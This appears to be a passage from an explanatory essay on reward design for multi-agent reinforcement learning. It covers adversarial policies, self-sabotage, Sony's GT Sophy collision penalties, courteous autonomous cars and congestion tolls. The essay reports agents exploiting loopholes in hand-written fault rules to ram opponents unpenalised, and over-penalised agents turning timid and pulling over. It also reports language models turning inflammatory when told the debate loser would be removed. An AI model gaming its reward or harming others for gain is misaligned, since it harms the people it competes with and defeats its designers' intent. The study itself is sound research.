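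A designer without access to the victim's value needs a substitute. Fujimoto and colleagues tried rewarding an attacker for making the victim's actions less predictable, which the attacker could estimate by watching. In the game Breakthrough, an agent with this kind of reward won almost no games, so the researchers looked at game length for signs that it was hindering the victim. Unpredictability is also an unreliable sign of harm because, as they note, the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random.

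Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems*, used more direct measures. Their attackers are neutral third parties, such as bystander units in the strategy game StarCraft II or other cars on a simulated road. They take no part in the victims' contest and have no access to the victims' reward. The researchers based the attacker's reward on a weighted sum of the victims' possible failures, mainly suffering damage or being delayed. Since a bystander sees only part of the environment, they also trained a neural network to estimate the reward at each step from the attacker's observations. They trained it on whether the victims had failed by the end of each episode.

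| Victims' task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

On the easier tasks, attackers trained with the estimated reward learned faster and did more harm than those trained with a traditional adversarial reward. On the hardest task, the two rewards worked about equally well. The victims were therefore little protected by the attackers not knowing their reward.

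A designer who can detect damage and delay without knowing another agent's reward could also use these measures to limit harm, by basing a penalty on them. The baseline failure rate would matter more to this designer than to an attacker. The car at the intersection failed 28% of the time without an attack, so penalizing every failure would punish nearby agents for accidents they had not caused.

### Self-sabotage

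Minimising another agent's return can fail even as a way of testing that agent. In adversarial training, the victim learns to raise its return while the adversary learns to lower it. Lauffer and colleagues show this failure in a cooperative game, where both players always receive the same payoff. The victim chooses between A and B, but the adversary has an action E that gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. The adversary therefore always plays E, which lowers its own payoff too, and the victim learns nothing because neither of its actions can improve the result.

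Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage. They define it as behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentive in the underlying game and results from training the agent on some other objective. Their remedy is to let the adversary use only policies that would be the best choice with at least one possible partner:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \ \text{for some}\ \pi'_{-i}$$

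Here $O_i$ is the adversarial objective, such as a low return for the victim, and $\pi'_{-i}$ is any policy the other players might use. $\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})$ is the set of best responses, the policies that give agent $i$ the highest return against $\pi'_{-i}$.

The constraint rules out E because no partner could make it a best response. If the victim plays A, the adversary now plays D, which is a best response to B. The victim still does poorly, but it can improve by playing B more often. Training settles when the victim plays A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.5 against any partner that meets the constraint. In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, because an adversary that minimises the victim's return is already maximising its own.

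The constraint is hard to impose directly, so Lauffer and colleagues approximate it with Rational Policy Gradient, an algorithm that adds an extra agent, the manipulator, to training.

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns to maximise its own reward there.
2. The algorithm calculates how the adversary's policy would change after one or more further learning steps.
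3. It plays this updated adversary with the victim in the original game and measures the victim's return.
4. It adjusts the manipulator so that the adversary, by learning to play well with the manipulator, will become a worse partner for the victim.
5. The adversary takes its real learning step, and the cycle repeats. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

The adversary also practises occasionally with the victim, so that unfamiliarity alone does not make it play badly. The adversary is never rewarded for harming the victim. Only the manipulator has that objective, which it can pursue only by changing what the adversary adapts to.

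The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. One trained policy scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 when paired with an adversary trained by the new method. The policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other in a cramped kitchen. The adversary moved counterclockwise, so each cook waited for the other to move. This failure is more useful to discover than one caused by an adversary that refuses to cook, because a well-meaning partner might also move counterclockwise.

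In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for different ways to play by training pairs of policies to do well with copies of themselves but badly with each other. Agents trained by two existing methods scored at least 220 with their copies but at most 2 with each other. They had learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser so that the other cook could not finish a dish. Agents trained by the new method scored 240 both with their copies and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen has few incompatible strategies.

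The table gives the victim's average reward in training and against three kinds of adversary in a version of the game STORM. Two agents collect red and green coins and do well if their colours match, but they cannot see each other's position. The "regret" adversary looks for behaviour that the victim handles badly but another agent handles well.

| Victim's training | In training | Unconstrained adversary | Constrained adversary | Constrained "regret" adversary |
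|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained adversarial training | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Constrained "regret" training | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unconstrained adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, so it could not distinguish a robust victim from a fragile one. Ordinary adversarial training failed for the same reason. The constrained adversary avoided sabotage, but only the "regret" adversary found the main weakness of the victim trained with copies of itself. The method is also not formally guaranteed to reach a rational policy, and the manipulators made training about three times slower in the experiments on finding different ways to play.

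The constraint rules out harm that is irrational for the agent causing it, but still allows harm that benefits that agent. In the paper's version of Chicken, the adversary can take an aggressive action that leaves the victim with −1 if it gives way and −10 if it does not. Aggression is the adversary's best response to a victim that gives way, so the adversary plays it with or without the constraint. To prevent harm that benefits the agent, a designer still needs to change the agent's own reward.

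### The case for and against training agents to obstruct

The main argument for this kind of training is that it finds weaknesses ordinary opponents miss. The runner in You Shall Not Pass had practised against many earlier versions of its opponent, yet the adversary beat it in a way that a competent blocker had no reason to try. Gleave and colleagues say such an attack gives a lower bound on how badly a policy can do, since a stronger adversary might do more harm.

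Repairing the weakness was harder. Further training against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. However, a runner that trained against both the adversary and a normal blocker lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%. The researchers also trained a new adversary against each repaired runner, and it won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the repair had led to physical interference instead of confusion. Peng and colleagues found a larger decline in normal performance when they retrained StarCraft victims. Success under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but success without an attack fell from 95% to 35%.

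Obstruction can also make agents more skilful. Bansal and colleagues placed an agent trained in the sumo contest in a simulated wind, with no opponent, and compared it with an agent trained only to walk. The sumo agent stayed up for an average of 372 steps at the weakest force tested and 123 at the strongest, compared with 179 and 95 for the walker. They attribute such skills to competition, because an opponent of similar ability always provides a suitable challenge. *Neural MMO* (2019) argues that competition only magnifies what agents can already learn from their environment. The humanoids' training partly supports this view, since they could not have learned from competition without the dense reward that first taught them to stand and walk.

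The argument against is that these agents learn harmful behaviour that their eventual tasks may not call for. The evidence for this is thinner. The wind test had no other agent to harm, and the other experiments did not move an adversary to a peaceful task to see whether it would keep obstructing. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from language models. When told that the loser of a debate would receive nothing and be removed from the platform, the models exaggerated and used inflammatory language more often than in an ordinary debate. A fair judge reduced this behaviour without changing its overall pattern. The cause was an instruction rather than training, but the result shows that a zero-sum framing can produce hostility that the task does not require.

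The objection is weaker when the adversary serves only as a test and the designer deploys the victim. But a victim that can withstand attacks may still harm its opponent. The runner gets its 1,000 points for crossing the line even if it knocks the blocker down. A racing agent also needs practice against aggressive drivers, but it may learn to drive aggressively itself unless its reward penalizes the harm it does to them.

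## Gran Turismo Sophy: penalising collisions without making a racer timid

A racing driver may overtake another car but may not knock it off the road to do so. The research company Sony AI had to teach this distinction to Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that races in the PlayStation driving simulator Gran Turismo Sport. The agent sets the steering and either the throttle or the brake ten times a second.

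On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy were due to race as a team against four of the world's best players. Just over a week before, Sony tested its latest agents against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. The agents crashed into opponents to push them aside and blocked them too aggressively when they tried to pass. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports feedback that officials would throw such agents out of the event.

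### The reward function

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022), the agent receives a weighted sum of reward terms after each step. The researchers tuned the weights by hand for each of the three tracks.

| Term | Value for one step | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | $\ell' - \ell$ | While the car is on the course |
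| Off-course penalty | $-(o' - o)\,k'^2$ | While the car is off the course ($k'$ is not squared on Sarthe) |
| Wall penalty | $-(h' - h)\,k'^2$ | During contact with a wall |
| Tyre-slip penalty | $-\sum_{j=1}^{4} \min(\lvert \rho'_j \rvert, 1)\,\lvert \theta'_j \rvert$ | On the two other tracks, not on Sarthe |
| Passing | $\sum_i (d_i - d'_i)$ | For opponents up to 20 m behind or 40 m ahead |
| Any-collision penalty | $-\max_i c'_i$ | During contact with any car |
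| Rear-end penalty | $-\sum_i c'_i f'_i\, \lVert \mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}'_i \rVert^2$ | During contact with a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | $-\max_i u'_i$ | On Sarthe only |

A prime marks a value after the step. For the agent's car, $\ell$ is its distance along the track in metres, $k$ is its speed in km/h, $\mathbf{v}$ is its velocity, $o$ is the total time it has spent off the course, and $h$ is the total time it has spent against a wall. For each of its tyres $j$, $\rho_j$ is the amount of slip and $\theta_j$ is the slip angle. For each opponent $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its velocity and $d_i$ is its distance ahead of the agent, which is negative if it is behind. Finally, $c_i$ is 1 during contact with opponent $i$, $f_i$ is 1 if that opponent is in front, and $u_i$ is 1 if the contact counts as unsporting; each is otherwise 0.

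The first four terms teach the agent to drive fast without cutting corners or losing control. But an agent trained on these terms alone would learn to follow a fast opponent and collect progress reward, rather than risk a crash by overtaking. Wurman and colleagues tested the effect of a passing reward in races between two teams of four, in which 19.5 points is a tie. Agents trained with the passing reward averaged 19.7 points, and agents trained without it averaged 14.9.

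The passing reward also becomes an equal penalty when an opponent gains ground on the agent. This encourages the agent to defend its position and prevents it from collecting unlimited reward by repeatedly overtaking a car and dropping back.

But this symmetry gives the agent a reason to harm its rivals, because it earns the same passing reward when a rival loses a metre as when it gains a metre on that rival by driving faster. If the agent bumps a car from 10 m ahead to 20 m behind, it collects 30 units, the same as for a clean overtake over that distance. When two cars close together both have this reward, one car's gain is the other's loss, so the term resembles the reward in the crossing-the-field example that subtracted B's return from A's. The collision penalties have to outweigh the incentive this creates.

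### A penalty for every collision

In its first tests against Polyphony's drivers, Sony penalised the agent for every collision it was in, whoever caused it. The agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near other cars or giving way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. This agent pulled to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, then drove around the track alone.

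A simple model, which does not come from Sony, shows why. Suppose that holding its line beside a rival gains the agent $g$ in reward. Doing so carries a probability $p$ of a collision that the agent causes and a probability $q$ of one that the rival causes. If each collision costs $w$, the agent does best to hold its line only when

$$g > w\,(p + q).$$

The agent can reduce $p$ by driving more precisely, but $q$ depends largely on the rival, and the surest way to reduce it is to keep away from the rival. If $w$ is high enough, even a small $q$ makes it too risky to drive near any other car. An agent that pulls over loses progress only until the other cars have passed, and can then drive on with no cars nearby to collide with.

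A human opponent could also exploit this by steering towards the agent, which raises $q$ and makes the agent give way. Sony's researchers worried about this. If the agent were penalised only for the collisions it caused, the condition would be $g > wp$, which a rival's threat would not affect. The researchers therefore tried to penalise the agent only when it was at fault.

### Why fault was hard to compute

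The game sends the agent a signal when two cars touch, but the signal doesn't show who caused the contact or whether it deserves a penalty. In competitive races, human officials called stewards decide both. They accept some accidental contact and consider the context, including the contact's immediate effect on the cars. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

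The same contact can have different causes. A driver may be unable to avoid hitting a leading car that brakes a fraction of a second earlier than the driver could have expected. A driver who brakes late to push the leading car wide may hit it at the same angle and speed. A steward can use a replay to compare what each driver did before the contact, but the researchers were trying to calculate a penalty from the situation at the moment of collision.

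Waiting for a later verdict would not have worked either, because the agent discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9896 per tenth of a second. A penalty that arrived a minute after a collision would have counted for about 0.2% of its value, too little to deter the agent.

Sony considered training a classifier that would learn from labelled collisions to predict which car was to blame. There were too few labelled collisions, so the researchers wrote rules by hand, based on their limited data and conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, but each time the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues likewise report that when they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. According to Sony AI, this caused the failed test before the July event.

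Sony's accounts do not describe the individual loopholes, but a hypothetical example is easy to construct. If a rule always assigned fault to the car behind, an agent could pull alongside a rival and push it off the track, or brake sharply in front of a following car. In both cases it would collect the reward for passing without a penalty.

Even a rule that correctly classified 95% of the collisions between human drivers could fail in this way. Its mistakes would matter little as long as drivers ignored the rule, but an agent that maximises reward will learn to cause the kinds of collision that the rule misclassifies. These may then become common even if they were once rare.

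### Combining a general penalty with selective ones

In the week before the event, Sony changed some training settings and trained a new batch of agents. The main change was to combine a small penalty for any collision with larger penalties for the worst ones.

The any-collision penalty applies regardless of who is at fault. It is the same size for a light touch as for a crash, and it doesn't increase if the agent touches two cars at once. But the agent receives a reward ten times a second, so a contact that lasts half a second can incur the penalty about five times.

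The rear-end penalty applies when the agent hits a car in front of it, and rises with the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities. A collision at a difference of 10 metres per second brings 25 times the penalty of one at 2 metres per second. The agent can therefore follow another car closely, because a light tap brings only a small penalty. Some of the penalties for faster collisions were large enough to make training unstable, so the researchers had to cap the size of the updates to the network that estimated the agent's return.

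The unsporting-collision penalty is a fixed amount. On a straight, it applies if the agent runs into the back of another car or sideswipes it. In a curve, it applies to every collision except one in which an opponent hits the agent from behind. Treating the agent as at fault by default in curves leaves fewer loopholes, but the agent is sometimes penalised for another driver's mistake. Wurman and colleagues added this penalty for Sarthe because collisions were especially hard to avoid at the track's high speeds, and because raising the any-collision penalty there had made the agent very timid.

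An invented example shows how the penalties work together. An agent catches a rival at a corner and has four options.

- It can wait behind the rival, which gains nothing.
- It can attempt a clean pass, which gains 20 but carries a 10% risk of contact. In 2% of attempts, there is contact and the fault rule assigns it to the agent.
- It can shove the rival aside in a way that the fault rule misses, which gains 30.
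- It can ram the rival, which gains 60 but always counts as the agent's fault.

| Penalty | Wait | Pass | Shove | Ram | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 30 | 60 | Ram |
| 250 for any contact | 0 | −5 | −220 | −190 | Wait |
| 50 for contact that counts as the agent's fault | 0 | 19 | 30 | 10 | Shove |
| 20 for any contact, plus 50 if it counts as the agent's fault | 0 | 17 | 10 | −10 | Pass |

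Raising the fault penalty in the third row would not help, because the shove never incurs it. In the last row, the small general penalty makes the shove less attractive than a clean pass, and the fault penalty deters ramming.

With a single penalty of 100 for any contact, passing would score 10, so the agent would also pass. But if the risk of contact rose to 30% in a crowded first corner, while the share that counts as the agent's fault stayed at 2%, passing would score −10 and the agent would wait. The combined penalties would give passing a score of 13 in that corner, so the agent would still pass.

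Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by training some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all. They then ran team races on Sarthe against copies of the agent that raced in October 2021 and counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of contacts that stewards might penalise. Agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards considered both variants much too unsportsmanlike. The selective penalties were therefore not enough without the general one, as the loophole explanation predicts.

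### Why the general penalty did not bring back timidity

The combined reward still penalised the agent for collisions that its opponents caused, and this kind of penalty had made earlier agents timid. Sony AI says the new agent was less timid because it had become better at driving near other cars and had practised against better opponents. In the simple model above, both changes reduce the probability of a collision, so the agent can still race closely when it is penalised regardless of fault.

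Part of the improvement came from the information the agent received about other cars. Sony first tried up to two dozen virtual rays that measured the distance to nearby cars. The rays missed cars that were between them or behind other cars, and the distances did not directly give a car's speed. The researchers then divided the area around the agent into a grid, but the agent could see only the nearer of two cars in the same cell, and its predictions could jump when a car crossed between cells.

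The final version used two lists of cars, one for those ahead and one for those behind, each ordered by how close the cars were in the race. Each entry included the car's position, velocity and acceleration relative to the agent. An agent that knows a neighbour is slowing down can avoid it without always leaving a wide gap. At one point in the October race, GT Sophy was side by side with an opponent on a straight. It expected a high return from driving straight on, even when the researchers moved it closer to the other car on a diagram, but a much lower return from turning into its opponent.

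### How training opponents affected aggression

Sony trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents. To compare the three sets of agents, it raced teams from each set on Sarthe against the October version of GT Sophy.

Agents that had raced only against the game's built-in drivers had middling scores and may have caused many collisions. According to Sony, the built-in drivers behaved too much alike, so the agents never learned to deal with anyone else. An agent can pass very close to a predictable car without touching it, but the same move may cause a crash when a different driver brakes early or takes another line.

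The second group of opponents were earlier agents prone to causing accidents. Practising against them made the new agents avoid other cars and race less competitively, which Sony compares to "learned helplessness". Contact was likely near an opponent whatever the agent did ($q$ in the model above was high near every car), so the agent did better by keeping its distance. This result probably depends on the any-collision penalty, because an agent that was not penalised for such contact would have had less reason to avoid it.

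The third group was a mixture of built-in drivers and earlier agents that behaved relatively well. Agents trained with this mixture had the best team scores and the fewest unsporting collisions. The same reward function can therefore produce reckless, avoidant or well-behaved agents depending on who they practise with, so a designer cannot judge a collision penalty from its formula alone.

Practising against copies of itself was not enough for Sophy either. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a human who brakes slightly earlier for a difficult corner than the agent would. An agent that has raced only against its own copies does not expect this and may hit the human's car and be penalised. They note that in zero-sum games such as chess and Go, one player's poor move cannot cause the other to be penalised.

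### The two races in 2021

Each event consisted of three races, with double points for the last one, on Sarthe.

| Event | Points for GT Sophy | Points for the humans | Collision rulings against GT Sophy | Collision rulings against the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 70 | 86 | Two infractions and one warning | One infraction |
| 21 October | 104 | 52 | Two penalties on Sarthe | One penalty and two warnings on Sarthe |

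The July agents avoided disqualification, but the changes may have made them too cautious. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the research paper, the researchers say the July agent was timid around other cars. At one point on Sarthe, it slowed down and moved over to let a human pass. It was also poor at starts and could not use its speed when the next car was 50 to 70 metres ahead.

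For October, the researchers improved the training exercises, used a larger network, slightly changed the reward and the information the agent received, and chose better opponents. GT Sophy took first and second place in all three races. Because these changes were made together, the better result cannot be credited to the reward alone. There were also too few collision rulings to judge whether the agents drove more or less cleanly than the humans, or more cleanly than they had in July.

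The start on Sarthe remained a problem. Eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends, and some bumping always occurred when humans took part. The researchers tried many reward variations to find an agent that test drivers would accept at the start but that did not lose too many places. In October, they used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in first place collided with a human driver in the opening bends, slid off the track and fell to last place, though it recovered to win.

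### Later versions and automatically written rewards

Sony released GT Sophy to players of Gran Turismo 7 for a limited time in February 2023 and made it a permanent part of the game that November. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and version 3.0 in December 2025. Sony AI says it trained version 2.1 to be more sportsmanlike, but its 2026 account gives no collision figures for any of these releases.

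Later research agents also combined a general penalty with a selective one. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) describes an agent that races using camera images. The agent receives a fixed penalty for any contact with another car and a further penalty equal to the square of the two cars' difference in speed. As the paper defines it, the second penalty depends on the severity of the collision, regardless of who was at fault.

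*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward of a more recent GT Sophy, which includes a constant penalty for any collision and a second penalty, based on squared relative velocity, that applies only if the agent is at fault according to a complex calculation. Sony therefore returned to estimating blame, but the constant penalty still covers collisions for which the agent is not judged at fault.

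That paper mainly tested whether a language model could write the reward instead. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a reward that would train an agent to win while following the rules and being sportsmanlike. They trained agents on its suggestions, used a second model to choose the best agent based on videos and driving data, and asked for improvements over four rounds. A final agent counted as acceptable only if it spent no more time off the course or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

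| Method | Acceptable agents | Agents with better average placings than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, with comments from a researcher | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with comments from a researcher | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, with comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Every reward function that the researchers analysed from the first method either penalised collisions or rewarded avoiding them. The hard part was finding the right details and weights. In one test, the researchers adjusted the weights of a poor reward until it matched a good one almost perfectly on a sample of driving. The retrained agent finished in better positions but had more collisions. Two rewards can apparently match on almost all recorded driving and still lead to different behaviour, perhaps because they differ in the few situations that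 matter most for sportsmanship.

These results come from races against built-in drivers. Contact time is also a crude measure of sportsmanship, because two cars rubbing doors for a second add more to it than a brief hit that spins one of them off the track.

### The role of human judgement

People decided what counted as good driving at every stage of the original project. The researchers saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them with automatic tests. A committee then reviewed rankings, plots and videos, and Polyphony's test drivers raced the finalists and gave their impressions. One referee objected in the *Peer Review File* that human expertise had gone into almost everything, including the choice of opponents and the final policy. The researchers replied that this expertise was necessary because nobody had precisely specified sportsmanship, and that systems that interact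 closely with people will generally need it.

The experiment on training opponents partly answers the referee's criticism. Sony used the last policy from each training run instead of selecting the best by hand, and the agents trained against mixed opponents still did well. However, the researchers had chosen those opponents by hand for their good behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the reward would produce a sportsmanlike agent without opponents already known to be sportsmanlike.

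People also disagree about which agents race well, which limits how precisely anyone can measure success. Ma and colleagues asked people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents on how well they won races while respecting rules and sportsmanship. Any two people agreed about 79% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had guessed, so a penalty that satisfied one group of stewards might not satisfy another.

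GT Sophy's speed makes the races against humans a weaker test of its conduct. J. Christian Gerdes, another referee, pointed out after the July event that the agent was so much faster on two of the tracks that it needed little skill at passing and stayed in front once it got there. A faster car also has less to gain from pushing others aside. Gerdes suggested racing the humans against earlier versions with lap times similar to the humans' own. The team races between versions of GT Sophy come closer to such a test because the cars were more evenly matched, but they did not include human opponents.

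The penalties cover only contact. The agent receives the same penalty for a gentle touch that sends a rival into a wall as for one with no consequences, because no term in the reward measures the rival's loss. Blocking isn't penalised unless the cars collide, and the passing reward encourages it. This may be acceptable in a race, where drivers are allowed to defend their position, but on a public road a car can do a great deal of harm just by making other drivers wait.

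## Road traffic: charging a driver for the delay it causes

A designer could also charge each car for the delay it causes others, which collision penalties like GT Sophy's do not cover. To set the charge, the designer has to decide what to measure the delay against and which car caused it.

### Two agents whose paths cross

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two deep Q-networks to cross a grid of 64 by 64 squares without getting in each other's way. Each agent starts at one edge and has to reach the opposite one. In one version of the task the agents start face to face, and in the other their paths cross at right angles. The paper describes the rewards without giving their sizes:

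- a reward for reaching the target edge;
- a large penalty for colliding with the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side;
- a small penalty for every frame until the agent arrives.

The agents started from symmetrical positions but learned different policies. One went straight to its target, while the other stepped aside when they met head-on and waited when their paths crossed at right angles. The roles depended on chance, because whichever agent first found the reward for arriving went on to straighten its route, and the other learned to avoid that agent.

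Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this with a payoff matrix. An agent gets $r_s$ for going straight and arriving, $r_a$ for arriving after avoiding the other agent, and $r_d$ for colliding, with $r_s > r_a > r_d$. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight | $r_d$, $r_d$ | $r_s$, $r_a$ |
| A avoids | $r_a$, $r_s$ | $r_a$, $r_a$ |

One agent going straight while the other avoids it is a Nash equilibrium. The researchers compare this outcome to Hawks and Doves, a model of animal conflict in which an aggressive strategy meets a peaceful one. Both agents face the same collision penalty, but only the avoiding agent bears the burden of preventing collisions.

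This inequality is hard to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r_s$ is 36, $r_a$ is 34 and $r_d$ is −100. Total welfare is 70 when one agent goes straight and 68 when both avoid, so a designer who cared only about the total would accept the unequal outcome. The agents could average 35 each by taking turns, but they would need a signal that both can see, such as a traffic light. Without one, each could go straight at random about 1.5% of the time, which is also an equilibrium and is fair, but each would then average only 34.

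A charge for delay would not help either. In this matrix, a driver that gives way loses 2 points whatever the other driver does, so the other driver cannot reduce its charge by giving way too. The charge can influence a driver only if that driver expects its choice to change what the other does.

### The courtesy term

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018), the robot car does form such expectations. It plans one second ahead, predicts the human driver's best response to each plan, and picks the plan with the lowest cost for itself. It then carries out the first tenth of a second and plans again. The costs are negative rewards that cover safety, speed, comfort and progress towards a goal. The researchers assume the robot has access to the human's cost function.

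They add a courtesy term to the robot's own cost:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda\, C_R^{\text{court}}, \qquad C_R^{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_H(u_R, u_H) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $u_R$ is the robot's plan, $u_H$ is the human's response, and $C_H$ is the resulting cost to the human. The baseline $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the human could have had in an alternative situation, and $\lambda$ is the weight the robot gives to the difference. Because of the maximum, the robot is penalized for leaving the human worse off than the baseline but not rewarded for leaving the human better off. Sun and colleagues base this asymmetry on evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

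They tried three baselines:

- **Absent:** the robot car is not on the road.
- **Helpful:** the robot car does whatever is best for the human.
- **Unchanged:** the robot car carries on as before, for example at the same speed.

In simulated lane changes and left turns, all three baselines gave the same result, because in each case the human would have kept going. The researchers used only the helpful baseline for the blocked lane.

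| Manoeuvre | Robot without the courtesy term | Robot with the courtesy term |
|---|---|---|
| Moving into the human's lane | Cuts in with a small gap, so the human brakes | Leaves a larger gap, or merges behind a faster human |
| Turning left across the human's path | Turns at once, so the human brakes | Waits in the junction until the human has passed |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass a blockage | Goes first, so the human brakes | Waits for the human to pass |

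The choice of baseline affected who went first when the human wanted to turn right and the robot was approaching from the left. With the absent or helpful baseline, the robot slowed down and let the human turn first. With the unchanged baseline, the robot went first, because the human would have had to slow down anyway if the robot had kept its speed.

Sun and colleagues considered charging the robot for the human's whole cost, but thought this might make it too conservative, since it would also be penalized for costs it had not caused. However, their helpful baseline leads to exactly the same choices. The human's cost can never fall below the best possible case, so taking the maximum has no effect. The robot therefore subtracts the same number from the cost of every plan it compares, which doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost. The unchanged baseline can lead to different choices,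 because several plans may leave the human no worse off than before, and the robot can choose freely among them.

But the unchanged baseline has the same weakness as inaction, because a robot car that has stopped across a lane would receive no penalty for staying there.

In another version of the blocked-lane test, a third car was behind the robot, and the robot was courteous only to the oncoming human. When $\lambda$ was high enough, the robot backed up to block the third car and keep it from holding up the human. Sun and colleagues describe this as collaborative but concede that it may not be practical on real roads. The behavior also shows that a charge for harming one road user can give an agent a reason to harm another.

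The researchers then tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They fitted cost functions to 100 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway and tested them on 53 others. The function with a courtesy term predicted the drivers' paths more accurately, and its predicted paths left more room for the driver behind. This suggests a way to estimate $\lambda$ from human behaviour, but Sun and colleagues warn that a designer may not want a car to imitate how people drive. They call $\lambda$ difficult to set, and leave open how a car could be courteous to many people at once.

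### Pigou's two roads

A driver who chooses a busy route may delay hundreds of other drivers by a second or less each. Economists have long proposed a marginal-cost toll, which equals the total delay a driver causes. A standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same two places. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of all drivers uses it.

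The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so selfish drivers all use it, and everyone's journey takes 1 hour. The average journey time for any split is

$$(1-x)\cdot 1 + x \cdot x = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 0.75 hours. Drivers do not reach this split by themselves because each one ignores the delay to the others. Suppose there are $N$ drivers. One more driver on the narrow road adds $1/N$ hours to the journey of each of the $xN$ drivers already there, or $x$ hours in total. The toll is therefore worth $x$ hours of a driver's time.

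With the toll, a driver on the narrow road spends $x$ hours travelling and pays a toll worth $x$ hours to them. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when $2x = 1$, so they split evenly.

| | Journey on the wide road | Journey on the narrow road | Average journey | Each driver's cost, including toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | Nobody uses it | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 |
| Toll, kept by the authority | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours | 1 |
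| Toll, shared equally among all drivers | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours | 0.75 |

The toll leaves drivers free to pursue their own aim, since each still chooses whichever road costs them less. But it does not make them better off unless they get the money back. Drivers on the wide road still take an hour, and those on the narrow road save half an hour but pay the equivalent in tolls. The authority collects the whole gain, an average of a quarter of an hour per driver. If it divides the money equally among all drivers, whichever road they take, everyone's cost falls to 0.75 hours. If it refunds the toll only to those who paid it, all drivers go back to the narrow road.

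In reinforcement learning, the toll is a number subtracted from an agent's reward, so there is no money to share out. The designer could add the same rebate to every agent's reward, but this would change neither the agents' behaviour nor anyone's journey. The passengers on the narrow road would still get the whole saving, and those on the wide road would get nothing. Sharing the saving would require the cars to take turns, as with the two agents on the grid, or would require real payments.

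The size of the toll also affects how many drivers take the narrow road. If the toll is $\beta x$, drivers split where $x + \beta x = 1$, so a share $x = 1/(1+\beta)$ takes it.

| Toll as a multiple of the delay caused ($\beta$) | Share on the narrow road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 hour |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.78 hours |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 hours |
| 3 | 25% | 0.81 hours |
| 9 | 10% | 0.91 hours |

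A very high toll is almost as bad as none, because it leaves the narrow road nearly empty. A low toll works well here but may not elsewhere. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a toll set too low could leave traffic about as slow as with no toll.

### Six rewards for automated vehicles

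Automated vehicles that learn their routes could receive such a charge through their reward. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents software for testing this kind of design. It combines a detailed traffic simulator with learning algorithms for the automated vehicles and behavioural models for the human drivers. Each simulated day, every driver, human or automated, chooses one of a few routes and follows it to the destination. The automated vehicles accelerate and keep their distance as the humans do, so any difference in travel time comes from the choice of route.

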